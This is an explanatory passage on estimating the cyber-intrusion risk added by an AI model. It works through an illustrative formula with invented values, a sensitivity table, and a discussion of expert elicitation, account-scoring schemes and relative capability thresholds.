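Here *a* is the probability that the model can carry out an intrusion alone, *n* is the number of attempts attackers would make with it, *s* is the share of those attempts that succeed, and *c* is the share of successes that wouldn't have happened without the model. The values below are invented. The last column shows how *E* changes when one input moves across its range and the others stay at their central values.

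| Input | Source | Central value | Range | Extra break-ins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, ability | Tests | 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.95 | 24 to 29 |
| n, attempts | Judgement | 1,000 | 100 to 10,000 | 3 to 270 |
| s, success rate | A few recorded campaigns | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.33 | 5 to 89 |
| c, share due to the model | Judgement | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 9 to 63 |

The central estimate is 0.9 × 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 27 break-ins. The number of attempts is a guess and can change the estimate by a factor of 100. The remaining uncertainty in the test changes it by a factor of about 1.2. Even a test that proved the model's ability beyond doubt would raise the estimate only to 30.

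The test is still useful for comparing models. If a different model fails the test and a drops to 0.05, the estimate falls to 1.5. By this estimate, the first model is 18 times as dangerous, and that ratio stays the same for any values of n, s and c, as long as the developer assumes the same values for both models.

But the formula assumes that a model that can't carry out an intrusion alone causes no extra break-ins, and the 2025 campaign contradicts this. Suppose skilled groups would cause ten extra break-ins a year with a model that needs their help, compared with 30 with one that can work alone. The estimate is then 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28 after a pass, and 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 10 = 11 after a failure. The ratio between the two estimates drops from 18 to about 2.5, so a failure is much less reassuring. This change comes from a judgement about attackers that the test didn't measure.

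Analysts usually fill such gaps by expert elicitation, asking several experts for a best guess and a range and then combining the answers. Experts have been wrong about AI in both directions. They greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would complete the core tasks in the virus laboratory trial, while AISI expected its hardened network to withstand attack for much longer than it did. Moving all expert estimates up or down therefore wouldn't correct them. A Bayesian network makes each estimate visible, so a critic can change one number and see whether the decision changes, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

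Guru and colleagues score each banned account from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the person poses, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Risk formulas usually multiply such factors, so someone who has built working malware but has no known victim would score zero. Adding the factors gives that person a score above zero, which helps investigators decide which cases to look at first. Guru and colleagues point out that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

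Defining thresholds as relative changes can also avoid some of the guesswork. One threshold in the AI company Magic's policy, as summarised by Jackson and colleagues, is a reduction of at least tenfold in what an expert attacker would have to spend to find zero-days. Testers could estimate this by comparing the cost of finding flaws in real software with and without the model. They wouldn't need to know how many attackers there are, but they would still have to justify a limit of tenfold rather than threefold.
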